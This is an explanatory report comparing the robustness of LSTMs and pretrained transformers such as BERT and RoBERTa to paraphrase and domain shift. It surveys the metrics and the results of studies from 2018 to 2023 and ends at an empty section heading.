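# Whether large-scale pretraining made language models more robust to paraphrase, 2019 to 2021

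## The models compared and the ways robustness was measured

A language model is robust to paraphrase if its answers stay the same when someone rewords the input without changing its meaning. For instance, a program that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable should give "a dull movie" and "a boring film" the same label. Until 2018, researchers commonly built such programs as recurrent neural networks, which read text word by word, and trained a new one for each task. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) then introduced a network already trained on about 3.3 billion words of books and encyclopedia articles, which needed only brief further training for each task. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) presented an improved version.

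Both networks set records on the standard tests of language understanding, but those tests mostly take their examples from the same source as the training data. A model can do well by relying on patterns of wording that hold only in that source. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups therefore compared the older networks with the newer ones on reworded inputs and on text from other sources. Their findings depend a good deal on which older network they chose and how they counted failures.

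### How an LSTM classifies a sentence

The usual older model was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Its input is a row of word vectors: each word becomes a list of numbers, typically 200 or 300 of them, which the program looks up in a table. The network takes the vectors in order and keeps a running memory. At word *t* it updates that memory like this:

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

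Here c_t is the memory, g_t is new content from the current word, h_t is the output at that word, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. The other three terms are gates, with values between 0 and 1. The gate f_t sets how much of the old memory the network keeps, i_t sets how much new content it adds, and o_t sets how much of the memory it outputs. All three depend on the current word and the previous output, so a "not" can change what the network does with the word after it.

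A classifier must then reduce these outputs, one per word, to a single vector. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) averaged the outputs of a 128-unit LSTM over the whole review. *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models* (Verma, Lal and colleagues, 2023) used an LSTM that reads in both directions and took the largest value in each position across the outputs. A final layer turns the vector into a probability for each label. These models were small by later standards. The LSTM that *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) compared with BERT had a single two-directional layer of 150 units.

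The LSTM's weights start out random and are learned only from the task's labelled examples. Researchers usually took the word vectors ready-made from GloVe or word2vec, which derive each word's vector from the words that appear near it in a very large body of text. "Movie" and "film" appear in similar contexts, so they have similar vectors. A network that has learned to treat "terrible" as a sign of a negative review therefore gets a similar input when a review contains "horrific".

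This help with synonyms has limits. A word has the same vector in every sentence, so the model receives identical input for the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" also have similar vectors, because they appear in similar contexts. Alzantot and colleagues had to correct their GloVe vectors before they could rely on a word's nearest neighbours being synonyms.

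### BERT, RoBERTa and fine-tuning

BERT is a transformer, a network that processes all the words of the input together instead of keeping a running memory. In each layer, a step called attention replaces each word's vector with a weighted mixture of all the words' vectors, using weights computed afresh for each input. After a few layers, the vector for "bank" therefore differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. BERT Base has 12 layers and 110 million adjustable weights, and BERT Large has 24 layers and 340 million.

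Pretraining means training the whole network on large amounts of unlabelled text before training it for a particular task. Devlin and colleagues pretrained BERT with two exercises. In the first, a program picks 15% of the words and word fragments at random, and the network predicts the originals from the text on both sides. The program replaces 80% of those picked with a blank, replaces 10% with a random fragment and leaves 10% unchanged. It doesn't blank them all because blanks never occur once the model is in use. In the second exercise, the network receives two passages and predicts whether the second followed the first in the source text, as it did in half the pairs.

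Neither task needs human labels. The first might make a model more robust to synonyms, since words with the same meaning fit the same blanks. But many opposites do too (soup can be too hot or too cold), so this needs testing.

Fine-tuning is the further training of a pretrained network on labelled examples of one task. Developers copy the pretrained weights, add a new output layer, and adjust all the weights on the task's examples. For a choice between two labels, the new layer on BERT Base has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, compared with the 110 million that pretraining has already set. Fine-tuning takes little computing time. Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the training data for each classification task in their main benchmark, and reported that any result in the paper could be repeated in an hour or less on a single Cloud TPU, a specialised processor that Google rents out.

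RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was trained differently. Liu and colleagues used over 160GB of text, compared with BERT's 16GB, adding news, web pages and stories to the original books and Wikipedia. They also dropped the task of predicting whether one passage follows another, chose new words to mask each time a sentence was repeated, raised the batch size from 256 sequences to about 8,000, and trained for longer. Differences between the two models may therefore not come from the extra text alone.

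The RoBERTa paper's step-by-step results show how much each change added. On MNLI, a large test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT Large scored 86.6%, and the new recipe scored 89.0% on the original 16GB of text. Using ten times as much text added 0.3 points, and training on it for five times as many steps added another 0.9, for a final score of 90.2%. Two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from the new recipe before any text was added, which is a reason not to treat RoBERTa as "BERT with more data". However, these scores measure accuracy on familiar kinds of data, and the split could be different for robustness.

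### What "without pretraining" meant

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested models on text from new sources. They counted an LSTM with word2vec vectors among the "models without pretraining", a common and rather misleading label. By their figures, the GloVe vectors in a supposedly non-pretrained model were learned from roughly 840 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), about 280 times the roughly 3 billion used to train BERT.

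Those baselines had pretrained word embeddings but no pretrained network. An LSTM baseline had to learn everything above the level of the single word from the task's labelled examples, including how "not" changes the next adjective, who did what to whom, and which half of a "but" sentence determines the overall judgment. A pretrained transformer such as BERT starts fine-tuning with all its layers already trained to predict words in context.

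The two also differ in architecture and size, and a difference in robustness could come from any of these. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) included a cleaner control, a BERT Base with the same layers as the ordinary one but trained only on the task, starting from random weights.

### The three tasks

Sentiment classification labels a text as favourable or unfavourable. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give the example "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", which is unfavourable although it contains no negative adjective. When they changed "film" to "films", a fine-tuned BERT gave the sentence a different label.

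In textual entailment, also called natural language inference, a model has to decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Many datasets also distinguish hypotheses that contradict the premise from those that neither follow from it nor contradict it. In an example from Alzantot and colleagues, the correct answer is entailment for the premise "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line" and the hypothesis "A runner wants to head for the finish line".

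In semantic similarity tasks, a model scores how close two sentences are in meaning. In a made-up example, "A man is slicing bread" should score high with "Someone is cutting a loaf" and lower with "A man is buying bread". On STS-B, the usual dataset, researchers report the correlation between the model's scores and human ratings. Because the answers are points on a scale rather than labels, robustness measures that count changed labels do not apply directly.

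### Paraphrases and natural shifts

In all three tasks, the right answer depends on what the text means. If a paraphrase preserves the meaning, the right answer stays the same, so a model that labels the two versions differently must be wrong at least once. An experimenter can detect this error without knowing which label is right, so paraphrase tests take unusually little work to score.

Some paraphrases change the correct answer. Morris and colleagues mention the task of telling Modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the label. In entailment tasks, a small change of emphasis can affect what follows from a sentence. Verma and colleagues had crowd workers approve every paraphrase as similar in meaning to its original, then checked the resulting 1,178 pairs by hand and removed 52, about 4%, because the old label might no longer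 hold.

A natural shift is a change of source, topic or style between training and test data that nobody designed to fool a model. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, trained models on short film reviews by professional critics and tested them on full-length reviews by ordinary viewers. Each review has its own meaning and correct answer, and none is paired with a paraphrase in the other set. A lower score on the second set may mean that the model relied on quirks of the first, or just that the second set is harder for any model. Testing several models on the same two sets helps separate these explanations, since the change in difficulty is the same for all of them.

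Paraphrase tests come in two forms. In a fixed rewording, the experimenter changes the text without querying the model, so every model gets the same inputs. In a synonym attack, a program queries the model and swaps words for near-synonyms until the prediction changes. The best-known example from this period is TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues. Because the attack tailors the inputs to each model, its results are closer to a worst case than to performance on users' ordinary rephrasing.

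### Four measures of robustness

The generalization gap measures robustness to natural shifts. It is the score on test data from the same source as the training data (in-distribution) minus the score on test data from a different source (out-of-distribution).

Two measures belong to attacks. After-attack accuracy is the share of all test examples that the model still classifies correctly once the attack has done its best on each. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct predictions that the attack overturns. Examples the model already had wrong stay wrong, so the two are linked:

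after-attack accuracy = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

The flip rate is the share of examples whose prediction changes after rewording, whether or not it was correct before. Usage varies, and *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) counts only right answers that turn wrong as "flips". It reports them as a percentage of the answers that were originally right, so its figure is similar to the attack success rate.

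The measures can give conflicting results, as an invented example shows. Two sentiment models each label ten reviews from the source they trained on and ten from elsewhere. Model A gets nine of the first ten and seven of the second ten right, while Model B gets six right in each set. An attack on the first ten reviews overturns five of A's nine correct answers and three of B's six. In a separate test, each of those ten reviews is paraphrased once. One of A's answers changes from right to wrong, while four of B's change, two from right to wrong and two from wrong to right.

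| Measure (invented data) | Model A | Model B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization gap | 90% − 70% = 20 points | 60% − 60% = 0 points | B |
| After-attack accuracy | 4 of 10 = 40% | 3 of 10 = 30% | A |
| Attack success rate | 5 of 9 = 56% | 3 of 6 = 50% | B |
| Flip rate | 1 of 10 = 10% | 4 of 10 = 40% | A |

The two attack measures rank the models differently on the same attack. Model A loses a larger fraction of its correct answers than Model B, but it had more of them and ends up with more. On the paraphrases, B scores six out of ten, exactly as before, even though four of its ten answers changed. Comparing accuracies alone would therefore make it look perfectly stable. Verma and colleagues chose the flip rate for this reason, and argue that a robust model should keep even a wrong answer when only the wording is different.

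None of the four measures means much without the original accuracy. On test sets with equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable reviews, a program that called every review favourable would have no generalization gap, a flip rate of zero and an attack success rate of zero. Its after-attack accuracy would be 50%, higher than that of either model in the table.

### Attacks before BERT

By 2018 researchers knew that older models often failed when the wording changed. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) rewrote sentences into new grammatical forms and tested LSTMs with GloVe vectors. At least one paraphrase turned a right answer wrong for 41.8% of film-review sentences and 33.8% of entailment pairs, though crowd workers accepted only about 77% of a sample of the successful paraphrases as valid. Ribeiro and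 colleagues used simple rules, such as changing "Who is" to "Who's", which together overturned 14.2% of correct answers in a visual question-answering system and 10.9% in a fastText sentiment classifier. The synonym attack by Alzantot and colleagues succeeded on 97% of the film reviews that an LSTM had classified correctly. It also succeeded on 70% of entailment pairs against a simpler network that added up word vectors; in one pair, replacing "runner" with "racer" changed the prediction from entailment to contradiction. In *How Vulnerable are Pre-trained Language Models?*, Chen, Ji and Evans noted that most attacks on text had been tested only on small, shallow models with a few feedforward or LSTM layers, which left open whether BERT would be more robust.

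## Tests on text from a different source

Hendrycks and colleagues made the main comparison of older and pretrained models under natural shifts, and concluded that pretrained transformers are considerably more robust. Their results support this for film reviews and semantic similarity. But on restaurant reviews an LSTM kept its accuracy as well as BERT did, and the paper reports no LSTM results for entailment.

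### The datasets and the models

Hendrycks and colleagues created a shift between training and test data by either splitting a dataset by its metadata or pairing it with a similar dataset from elsewhere. They used seven datasets, four of which consist of reviews. They paired SST-2, which contains critics' short film reviews, with IMDb, which contains viewers' full-length ones, and trained models on each and tested them on the other. They split Yelp's restaurant reviews into American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese food, and drew 50,000 Amazon product reviews from each of seven categories, five of clothing and two of entertainment. Models had to label the film and restaurant reviews as favourable or unfavourable and predict the star ratings of the Amazon reviews.

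The other three datasets cover different tasks. The semantic similarity tests used four parts of STS-B, two made up of captions (Images and MSRvid) and two of news sentences (Headlines and MSRpar). ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension dataset built on news articles, divides into stories from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The entailment tests used three genres of MNLI, with models trained on transcribed telephone calls and tested on letters and transcribed face-to-face conversations.

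They tested thirteen models. The simplest was a bag of words, which ignores word order. Six more combined word2vec or GloVe vectors by averaging them or by passing them through an LSTM or a convolutional network, which detects patterns in short runs of neighbouring words. The eighth, Document QA, was a reading-comprehension system that used GloVe vectors. The remaining five were pretrained transformers: BERT Base, BERT Large, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT.

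### Film reviews and sentence similarity

The table gives each model's score on its own source, followed by its score on the new one. Film-review scores are percentages of correct labels. Similarity scores are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Trained on → tested on | LSTM, word2vec | LSTM, GloVe | BERT Base | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDb | 87.5 → 78.0 | 87.4 → 82.1 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
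| IMDb → SST-2 | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.3 → 79.9 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
| Images → MSRvid | 75.7 → 38.3 | 79.8 → 43.1 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| MSRvid → Images | 85.9 → 45.6 | 85.6 → 49.0 | 92.4 → 85.8 | 94.9 → 90.4 |
| Headlines → MSRpar | 66.2 → −1.9 | 69.9 → 25.4 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
| MSRpar → Headlines | 46.7 → 10.3 | 46.7 → 15.6 | 78.8 → 73.0 | 86.8 → 83.9 |

The paper's best-known result is that an LSTM's performance on semantic similarity fell by "over 35%" while RoBERTa's rose slightly, which matches the third row. The 35% is in points of correlation, and as a share of the starting score the fall is close to half. RoBERTa's rise was a tenth of a point, its best result of the four pairs. On the other three it lost 2.9, 4.6 and 15.8 points. The LSTMs lost more than 30 points on every pair, and the scores from the word2vec version trained on headlines had no useful relation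 to the human ratings of MSRpar.

On film reviews the contrast is smaller and depends on the word vectors. An LSTM trained on IMDb lost 26.3 points on SST-2 with word2vec but only 11.4 with GloVe, against 4.3 for BERT Base. When trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, the GloVe LSTM lost 5.3 points, the same as BERT Large, and a convolutional network with GloVe vectors lost 3.8, less than either BERT model. Taken alone, the drops between these two datasets show no general advantage for pretraining.

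The Yelp results also show no robustness gain from pretraining. Averaged over the twelve pairings of cuisines, the word2vec LSTM and BERT Base both lost 0.8 points of accuracy on the unfamiliar cuisine, and RoBERTa lost 0.9. BERT Base was about 2.7 points more accurate than the LSTM on both familiar and unfamiliar cuisines. Reviews of different cuisines evidently use similar language, so this was a weak test of any model.

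For MNLI and Amazon, Hendrycks and colleagues report results only for pretrained models. On MNLI, BERT Base trained on telephone calls scored 81.4% on calls, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. On Amazon reviews, it performed well when the reviews shifted between men's and women's clothing but poorly when they shifted from baby clothing to music. These results show that BERT can withstand some shifts, but not whether it withstands them better than an LSTM would.

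### Recognising unfamiliar text

Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether models are less confident about text they can't handle. They trained classifiers on the film reviews in SST-2, then ran them on text from five other sources, including newsgroup posts, image captions and sentences from a translation dataset. They treated low confidence as a sign that a text came from another source. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the texts from other sources and measured the share of film reviews flagged by mistake. Random guessing would flag 95% of the reviews.

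Averaged over the five sources, the false-alarm rate was 92.2% for the word2vec LSTM, 85.4% for the GloVe LSTM, 33.0% for BERT Base and 43.0% for RoBERTa. On newsgroup posts, the bag-of-words model and the models that averaged word vectors had false-alarm rates of 100%, which is worse than chance. These models typically assigned higher confidence to posts on motorcycles or computer hardware than to the film reviews they had been trained to classify.

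A second measure, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a model scores text from a different source as more anomalous than a film review. Chance is 50%. The word2vec LSTM scored 49.3%, the GloVe LSTM 60.4%, BERT Base 88.1% and RoBERTa 88.7%. The older models ranged from useless to mildly useful, while the pretrained ones were good but still made mistakes. RoBERTa had a false-alarm rate of 65% on the translation sentences.

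This is an advantage in practice, because a system whose confidence is informative can pass doubtful cases to a person. But it bears only indirectly on paraphrase, because a reworded film review is still a film review. A model could be rightly confident that the reworded review belongs with other film reviews and still give it a different label from the original.

### Whether the LSTMs had a fair test

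The largest differences are in semantic similarity, where the older models were at a disadvantage. Hendrycks and colleagues had each of them encode the two sentences as separate vectors and used the cosine of the angle between the vectors as the similarity score, so no part of the model compared the words of one sentence with those of the other. BERT receives both sentences together, and its attention layers can match "slicing" in one with "cutting" in the other. Some of the LSTM's deficit may therefore come from the way it compared sentences. The paper describes the same cosine design for entailment but reports no entailment scores for older models, so this problem affects only the similarity results.

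The word2vec convolutional network also used cosine scoring, but its score fell by 19.8 points from Images to MSRvid, about half the LSTM's drop. Cosine scoring therefore can't fully explain the LSTM's drop. The LSTM seems to have been a poor choice for this task, even among the older models.

*Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) compared BERT and RoBERTa with a stronger baseline for sentence pairs, ESIM, a bidirectional LSTM on GloVe vectors that uses attention to align the words of the two sentences. Desai and Durrett trained all three models on SNLI, an entailment dataset, and tested them on MNLI, averaging over five runs. Accuracy fell from 88.3% to 60.9% for ESIM, from 90.0% to 73.5% for BERT and from 91.2% to 78.8% for RoBERTa. The gap between BERT and ESIM grew from less than two points on SNLI to more than twelve on MNLI, although ESIM was designed for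 this task. This is better evidence for pretrained models than the similarity scores, and it supplies the baseline that was missing for MNLI.

Desai and Durrett also tested paraphrase detection, in which a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. Of their tasks, this is the closest to the subject of this report. They trained the models on pairs of questions from Quora and tested them on pairs of tweets. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points for BERT, 4.4 for RoBERTa and 3.8 for ESIM, an LSTM with attention. RoBERTa therefore lost more accuracy than ESIM, though it was still more accurate on the tweets, at 86.7% against 84.0%.

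### Harder text or a less robust model

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, proposed a second reference point, to tell a less robust model from harder text. Write S→T for the score of a model trained on source S and tested on target T. The generalization gap is then (S→S) − (S→T). Their target drop compares S→T with the score of the same kind of model trained on the target itself:

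target drop = (T→T) − (S→T)

The two measures differ by (S→S) − (T→T), which reflects how much harder the target is even for a model trained on it. Calderon and colleagues computed both for more than 14,000 shifts. Among fine-tuned models, this difference in difficulty accounted for 83% of the variation in the generalization gap for entailment and 34% for sentiment. Many large gaps therefore had little to do with a failure to generalize.

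Hendrycks and colleagues trained models in both directions on several datasets, so target drops can be calculated from their tables. On film reviews, this measure favors the pretrained models more than the generalization gap does. The GloVe LSTM and BERT Large both had a generalization gap of 5.3 points from SST-2 to IMDb. But an LSTM trained on IMDb reaches 91.3% there, 9.2 points more than the one trained on SST-2. For BERT Large, the difference is 4.6 points. IMDb is the easier dataset for the LSTM, so its generalization gap understated the loss from training on SST-2 by 3.9 points.

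The semantic similarity results hardly change. The GloVe LSTM's target drops range from 21 to 54 points, and BERT Base's range from 3 to 14. Part of BERT Base's largest gap, the 17.1 points from Headlines to MSRpar, is due to difficulty, since the model scores only 78.8 on MSRpar even when trained on it.

On reading comprehension, the transformers' apparent advantage disappears once question difficulty is taken into account. Document QA lost 9.3 points when it moved from CNN to the *Daily Mail*, while BERT Base lost 6.6, and Hendrycks and colleagues plotted these results as an example of the transformers' advantage. But both kinds of model gained accuracy when moved from the *Daily Mail* to CNN, because the *Daily Mail* questions are harder, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention beside the scores. The target drops are 1.1 and 2.1 points for Document QA and 1.5 and 1.4 for BERT Base, so neither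 model had much trouble with the change of newspaper.

### Comparing models that start equal

The gap has another weakness. BERT usually starts with a higher score than the LSTM, and better models might lose less under a shift whatever made them better. The way to check is to ask how well a model does on new text given its score on familiar text. Researchers plot one score against the other for many models, fit a trend, and measure how far a given model lies above it. They call this distance effective robustness:

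effective robustness = out-of-distribution score − the score that the trend predicts from the in-distribution score

Hendrycks and colleagues called greater accuracy a "flawed explanation" for pretrained models' robustness, because higher accuracy doesn't reliably shrink the gap. In question answering, however, accuracy explains nearly all of the difference in robustness. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, built new test sets for SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. They followed the original crowdsourcing procedure and changed only the source of the passages, using new Wikipedia articles, the *New York Times*, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. They then tested over 100 systems submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard, scoring them by F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the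 right one.

On the fresh Wikipedia articles, scores hardly changed, so years of competition on the same test had not made scores on it misleading. On the other three sources, the systems lost an average of 3.8, 14.0 and 17.4 points. The researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves and lost 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points, so the passages were not much harder for people.

BERT had a much smaller generalization gap than its predecessors, but the gap was what one would expect of any system with its SQuAD score, pretrained or not. BERT-Large scored 92.7 on SQuAD and 80.8 on Amazon reviews, a loss of 11.9 points, while BiDAF, an LSTM-based system from 2016, lost 21.0, from 77.2 to 56.2. Old and new systems followed a single trend, on which one extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.36 extra points on Amazon. Miller and colleagues found that the trend was even straighter on a probit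 scale, which converts each percentage into a position on a normal curve, so that a point counts for more near 100% than near 50%. Converting the scores above to that scale gives nearly equal falls, 0.59 for BiDAF and 0.58 for BERT-Large.

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, repeated the test with over 350 models and 15 new sources. Models fine-tuned on SQuAD in the ordinary way again followed one trend between SQuAD scores and scores on new sources, regardless of transformer type. The exceptions, models that saw few or no SQuAD examples and worked from instructions or a handful of demonstrations, did better on new sources than their SQuAD scores predicted. The best model given demonstrations did about as well on new sources as the best fine-tuned model, despite scoring over 10 points lower on SQuAD.

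The results are different for sentiment and entailment. In Hendrycks and colleagues' film-review tests, a GloVe LSTM and BERT Base, both trained on IMDb, had nearly equal accuracy on IMDb, at 91.3% and 91.8%. On SST-2 they scored 79.9% and 87.6%. The half-point difference on IMDb is very unlikely to explain a lead of almost eight points on SST-2. The word2vec convolutional network scored 91.0% on IMDb and 83.0% on SST-2, so the size of BERT's lead again depends on which model it is compared with, but BERT stays clearly ahead. On entailment, ESIM and BERT also had similar scores on the original test set and very different scores on the new one.

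*Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compared models at the same in-distribution accuracy by fine-tuning each one on samples of different sizes and interpolating between the results. One experiment used versions of RoBERTa pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens. At equal accuracy, more pretraining raised the average score on new sources for entailment and sentiment, but made no significant difference for question answering. The comparisons with LSTMs show the same division between tasks. These results suggest that the advantage on sentiment and entailment is not just a by-product of higher in-distribution accuracy, and that it doesn't extend to every task.

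Some results differ from the average. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models on SST-2 and tested them on IMDb, larger models did worse than smaller ones with the same SST-2 accuracy. The researchers attributed this to text length, saying that models fine-tuned only on single sentences have trouble with whole paragraphs and that greater size didn't help.

### Were the shifts hard enough?

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argue that popular pairs of datasets are too alike to test robustness. Their main example is SST and IMDb, which both contain film reviews. The pair scores 85 out of 100 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, whereas SST and Amazon reviews score 34. They trained T5, a large pretrained model, on Amazon reviews and tested it on harder targets. It scored 90.9% on Amazon, 75.2% on SST, 49.9% on tweets and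 47.4% on DynaSent, a set that includes sentences written to fool a model. Even with three possible labels (favourable, unfavourable and neutral), the last two scores are poor.

If the objection is right, the success of BERT and RoBERTa on film reviews is less impressive than it looked, and the word2vec LSTM's loss of 26 points between two sets of film reviews is worse. But Yuan and colleagues gave priority to datasets on which the model's score dropped most, so their results were bound to show large drops. Calderon and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that collections of especially difficult examples exaggerate the problem. They found that over ordinary changes of topic, RoBERTa Large lost an average of 3.0 points in sentiment and 1.5 across genres of MNLI, in line with what Hendrycks and colleagues had reported for MNLI. The loss was 23.9 points when the task was to judge opinions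 about particular features of a product, such as a laptop's battery, so no single figure describes how robust a pretrained model is to a change of source.

Yuan and colleagues also found that the relation between scores on familiar and new data varied by task. For sentiment, it was a straight line. For question answering, scores on new data rose slowly at first and faster later. For entailment, the relation was often V-shaped, with scores on new data falling and then rising as MNLI scores improved. They suspect that weaker models begin by learning shortcuts, such as counting shared words. Estimates of effective robustness that assume a straight line are therefore more reliable for sentiment than for entailment, where it is better to compare models with nearly the same MNLI score.

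By 2023 some of the older tests had become too easy to be informative. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, fine-tuned 19 transformers on the most commonly used datasets. For 14 combinations of training and test source, at least one model scored above 90% on test data from the training source and lost no more than three points on data from the other source. Nearly all the combinations for paraphrase identification did not meet this standard. None of these re-measurements from 2022 and 2023 included an LSTM, so they refine the method of the original comparison but do not repeat the comparison itself.

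### Two contrary results

Waheed, Goyal and colleagues (2021), in *BloomNet*, reported that the performance of pretrained transformers fell by about 20% on text from a different source, and that other models lost as much. The task was to sort exam questions by the kind of thinking they require, from recalling facts to evaluating an argument. The researchers trained the models on 600 questions and tested them on 141 from other collections. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 68.7% and an LSTM's from 58.5% to 47.1%. RoBERTa lost slightly more points but a slightly smaller share of its accuracy, 16% against 20%. With 141 test questions, and an LSTM whose score varied by about four points between training runs, neither difference means much. The result is evidence against the idea that a change of source barely affects pretrained models. RoBERTa still classified far more of the new questions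 correctly than the LSTM did. Like Miller and colleagues, the researchers found that scores on new data rose in line with scores on familiar data.

The second result concerns mistakes in the training labels. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, trained ten of the models from Hendrycks and colleagues' study on SST-2 and IMDb after randomly flipping between 0% and 90% of the training labels, leaving the test data unchanged. Their robustness score is higher the less a model's accuracy changes from one noise level to the next, regardless of how accurate the model is. LSTMs scored 245 and transformers 110. A model that only added up word2vec vectors scored highest. In one of the paper's tables, its accuracy stayed near 80% at every noise level except 50%, where the labels carry no information and all ten models fell to about chance.

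The underlying accuracies are hard to interpret because two tables in the paper's appendix conflict. With 30% of labels flipped, one table lists BERT Large at 88.0% and RoBERTa Large at 88.7%, ahead of the two LSTMs at 81.7% and 82.9%. The other lists the same transformers at 72.5% and 69.8%, well behind the LSTMs. The transformers lost more points than the LSTMs in both tables, so the claim that label noise hurt them more still holds. Whether they ended up less accurate depends on which table is right. Mishra and colleagues were also studying how wrong labels affect what a model learns, which is a different problem from how a trained model handles paraphrased inputs.

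### What a change of source leaves open about paraphrase

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately chose natural shifts over adversarial examples, which they described as "often disconnected from real-world performance concerns". They excluded question paraphrasing, among other methods. This is reasonable for testing how a review classifier will do on next year's reviews, but none of their tests yields a flip rate, meaning how often paraphrasing an input changes the model's prediction.

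Accuracy on new text still puts some limit on how often ordinary rewording can change an answer. Take a model with two labels that is right on a share *a* of some texts, and suppose it is right equally often on paraphrases of them. At most 1 − *a* of its answers can go from right to wrong, and at most 1 − *a* from wrong to right, so

flip rate ≤ 2(1 − *a*)

RoBERTa, trained on SST-2, labelled 92.8% of IMDb reviews correctly. If it were at least as accurate on paraphrases of those reviews, paraphrasing could change at most 14.4% of its labels, twice its error rate. For the word2vec LSTM, which was 78.0% accurate, the limit would be 44%. In this limited way, high accuracy on text from a different source is evidence of stability under paraphrase.

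The argument assumes that paraphrases are no harder than the originals, which may not be true. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that much later models scored significantly lower when the questions in standard benchmarks were paraphrased, although the models' ranking stayed fairly stable. The limit also applies to only one paraphrase per text. A synonym attack can try hundreds of versions of the same review and needs only one that the model gets wrong, so a model can classify nearly every review that people write correctly and still misclassify at least one close rewording of most of them.

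## Tests with paraphrases and word changes fixed in advance

The most direct comparison of older and pretrained models on the same fixed rewordings uses PaRTE, a set of paraphrased entailment examples that Verma and colleagues published in 2023. BERT and RoBERTa changed their answers about half as often as an LSTM, but the LSTM could barely do the task. On tasks that older models did well, pretraining sometimes made a large difference and sometimes made none.

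### Building PaRTE

Verma and colleagues took 2,400 premise-hypothesis pairs from the test sets of three entailment competitions of the mid-2000s. A paraphrasing program wrote three new versions of each sentence, 14,400 in all. Most were nearly the same as the originals, so the researchers divided the number of words each version shared with its original by the number that appeared in either, and discarded versions that scored above 0.75. That left 2,449 versions, about one in six.

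Crowd workers then rated how close each remaining sentence was in meaning to its original, on a scale from 0 to 100, and marked any that were ungrammatical. The researchers kept 1,350 sentences, requiring a score above 75. Where several versions of a sentence passed, they used the highest-rated one. After they checked the labels by hand, PaRTE had 1,126 pairs: 602 with a new hypothesis, 402 with a new premise and 122 with both.

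The paraphrases are close to the originals but not always exact. In the paper's main example, the premise is that security for a summit "is expected to top $150 million", and the paraphrase has "will top", which is a stronger claim. The label is still correct because the hypothesis, that more than $150 million will probably be spent, follows from either version.

### Flip rates and accuracy

Verma and colleagues tested a bag-of-words model that averaged GloVe vectors, a two-layer bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), BERT Large and RoBERTa Large. The competitions' training sets were too small, so they trained all four on MNLI and counted both "contradiction" and "neutral" as "not entailed". They also tested GPT-3, a much larger pretrained model from OpenAI, with no training on the task. They gave it a premise and a hypothesis, asked whether one entails the other, and required a yes or no answer.

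| Model | Accuracy, originals | Accuracy, paraphrases | Flip rate | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 53.99% | 54.70% | 15.27% | 172 |
| BiLSTM | 51.59% | 51.24% | 16.69% | 188 |
| BERT | 72.11% | 72.55% | 9.50% | 107 |
| RoBERTa | 83.83% | 82.59% | 7.99% | 90 |
| GPT-3 | 80.90% | 79.12% | 10.12% | 114 |

Accuracy barely moved because the answers that became right largely offset those that became wrong. With only two labels, no other kind of change is possible, so if a model loses *L* right answers and gains *G*, then

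flip rate = (L + G) / 1,126

change in accuracy = (G − L) / 1,126

BERT changed 107 answers and got five more right than before, so 51 answers must have gone from right to wrong and 56 from wrong to right. Its accuracy rose slightly even though it changed nearly one answer in ten. RoBERTa changed 52 answers from right to wrong and 38 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by just over a percentage point.

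The gap between BERT and the BiLSTM is 81 examples, far too many to be chance, but the differences among the pretrained models are much smaller. Verma and colleagues note that GPT-3 was more accurate than BERT but changed more answers, and suggest that better performance may not automatically bring robustness. That may be true, but a difference of only seven changed answers between GPT-3 and BERT is weak evidence for it.

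All five models had flip rates 3.6 to 6.0 points higher when both sentences were new than when only one was. Larger changes of wording therefore made the pretrained models less stable too, although this comparison uses only 122 pairs. The flip rates were nearly the same whether the correct answer was "entailed" or "not entailed".

### Right answers and wrong answers

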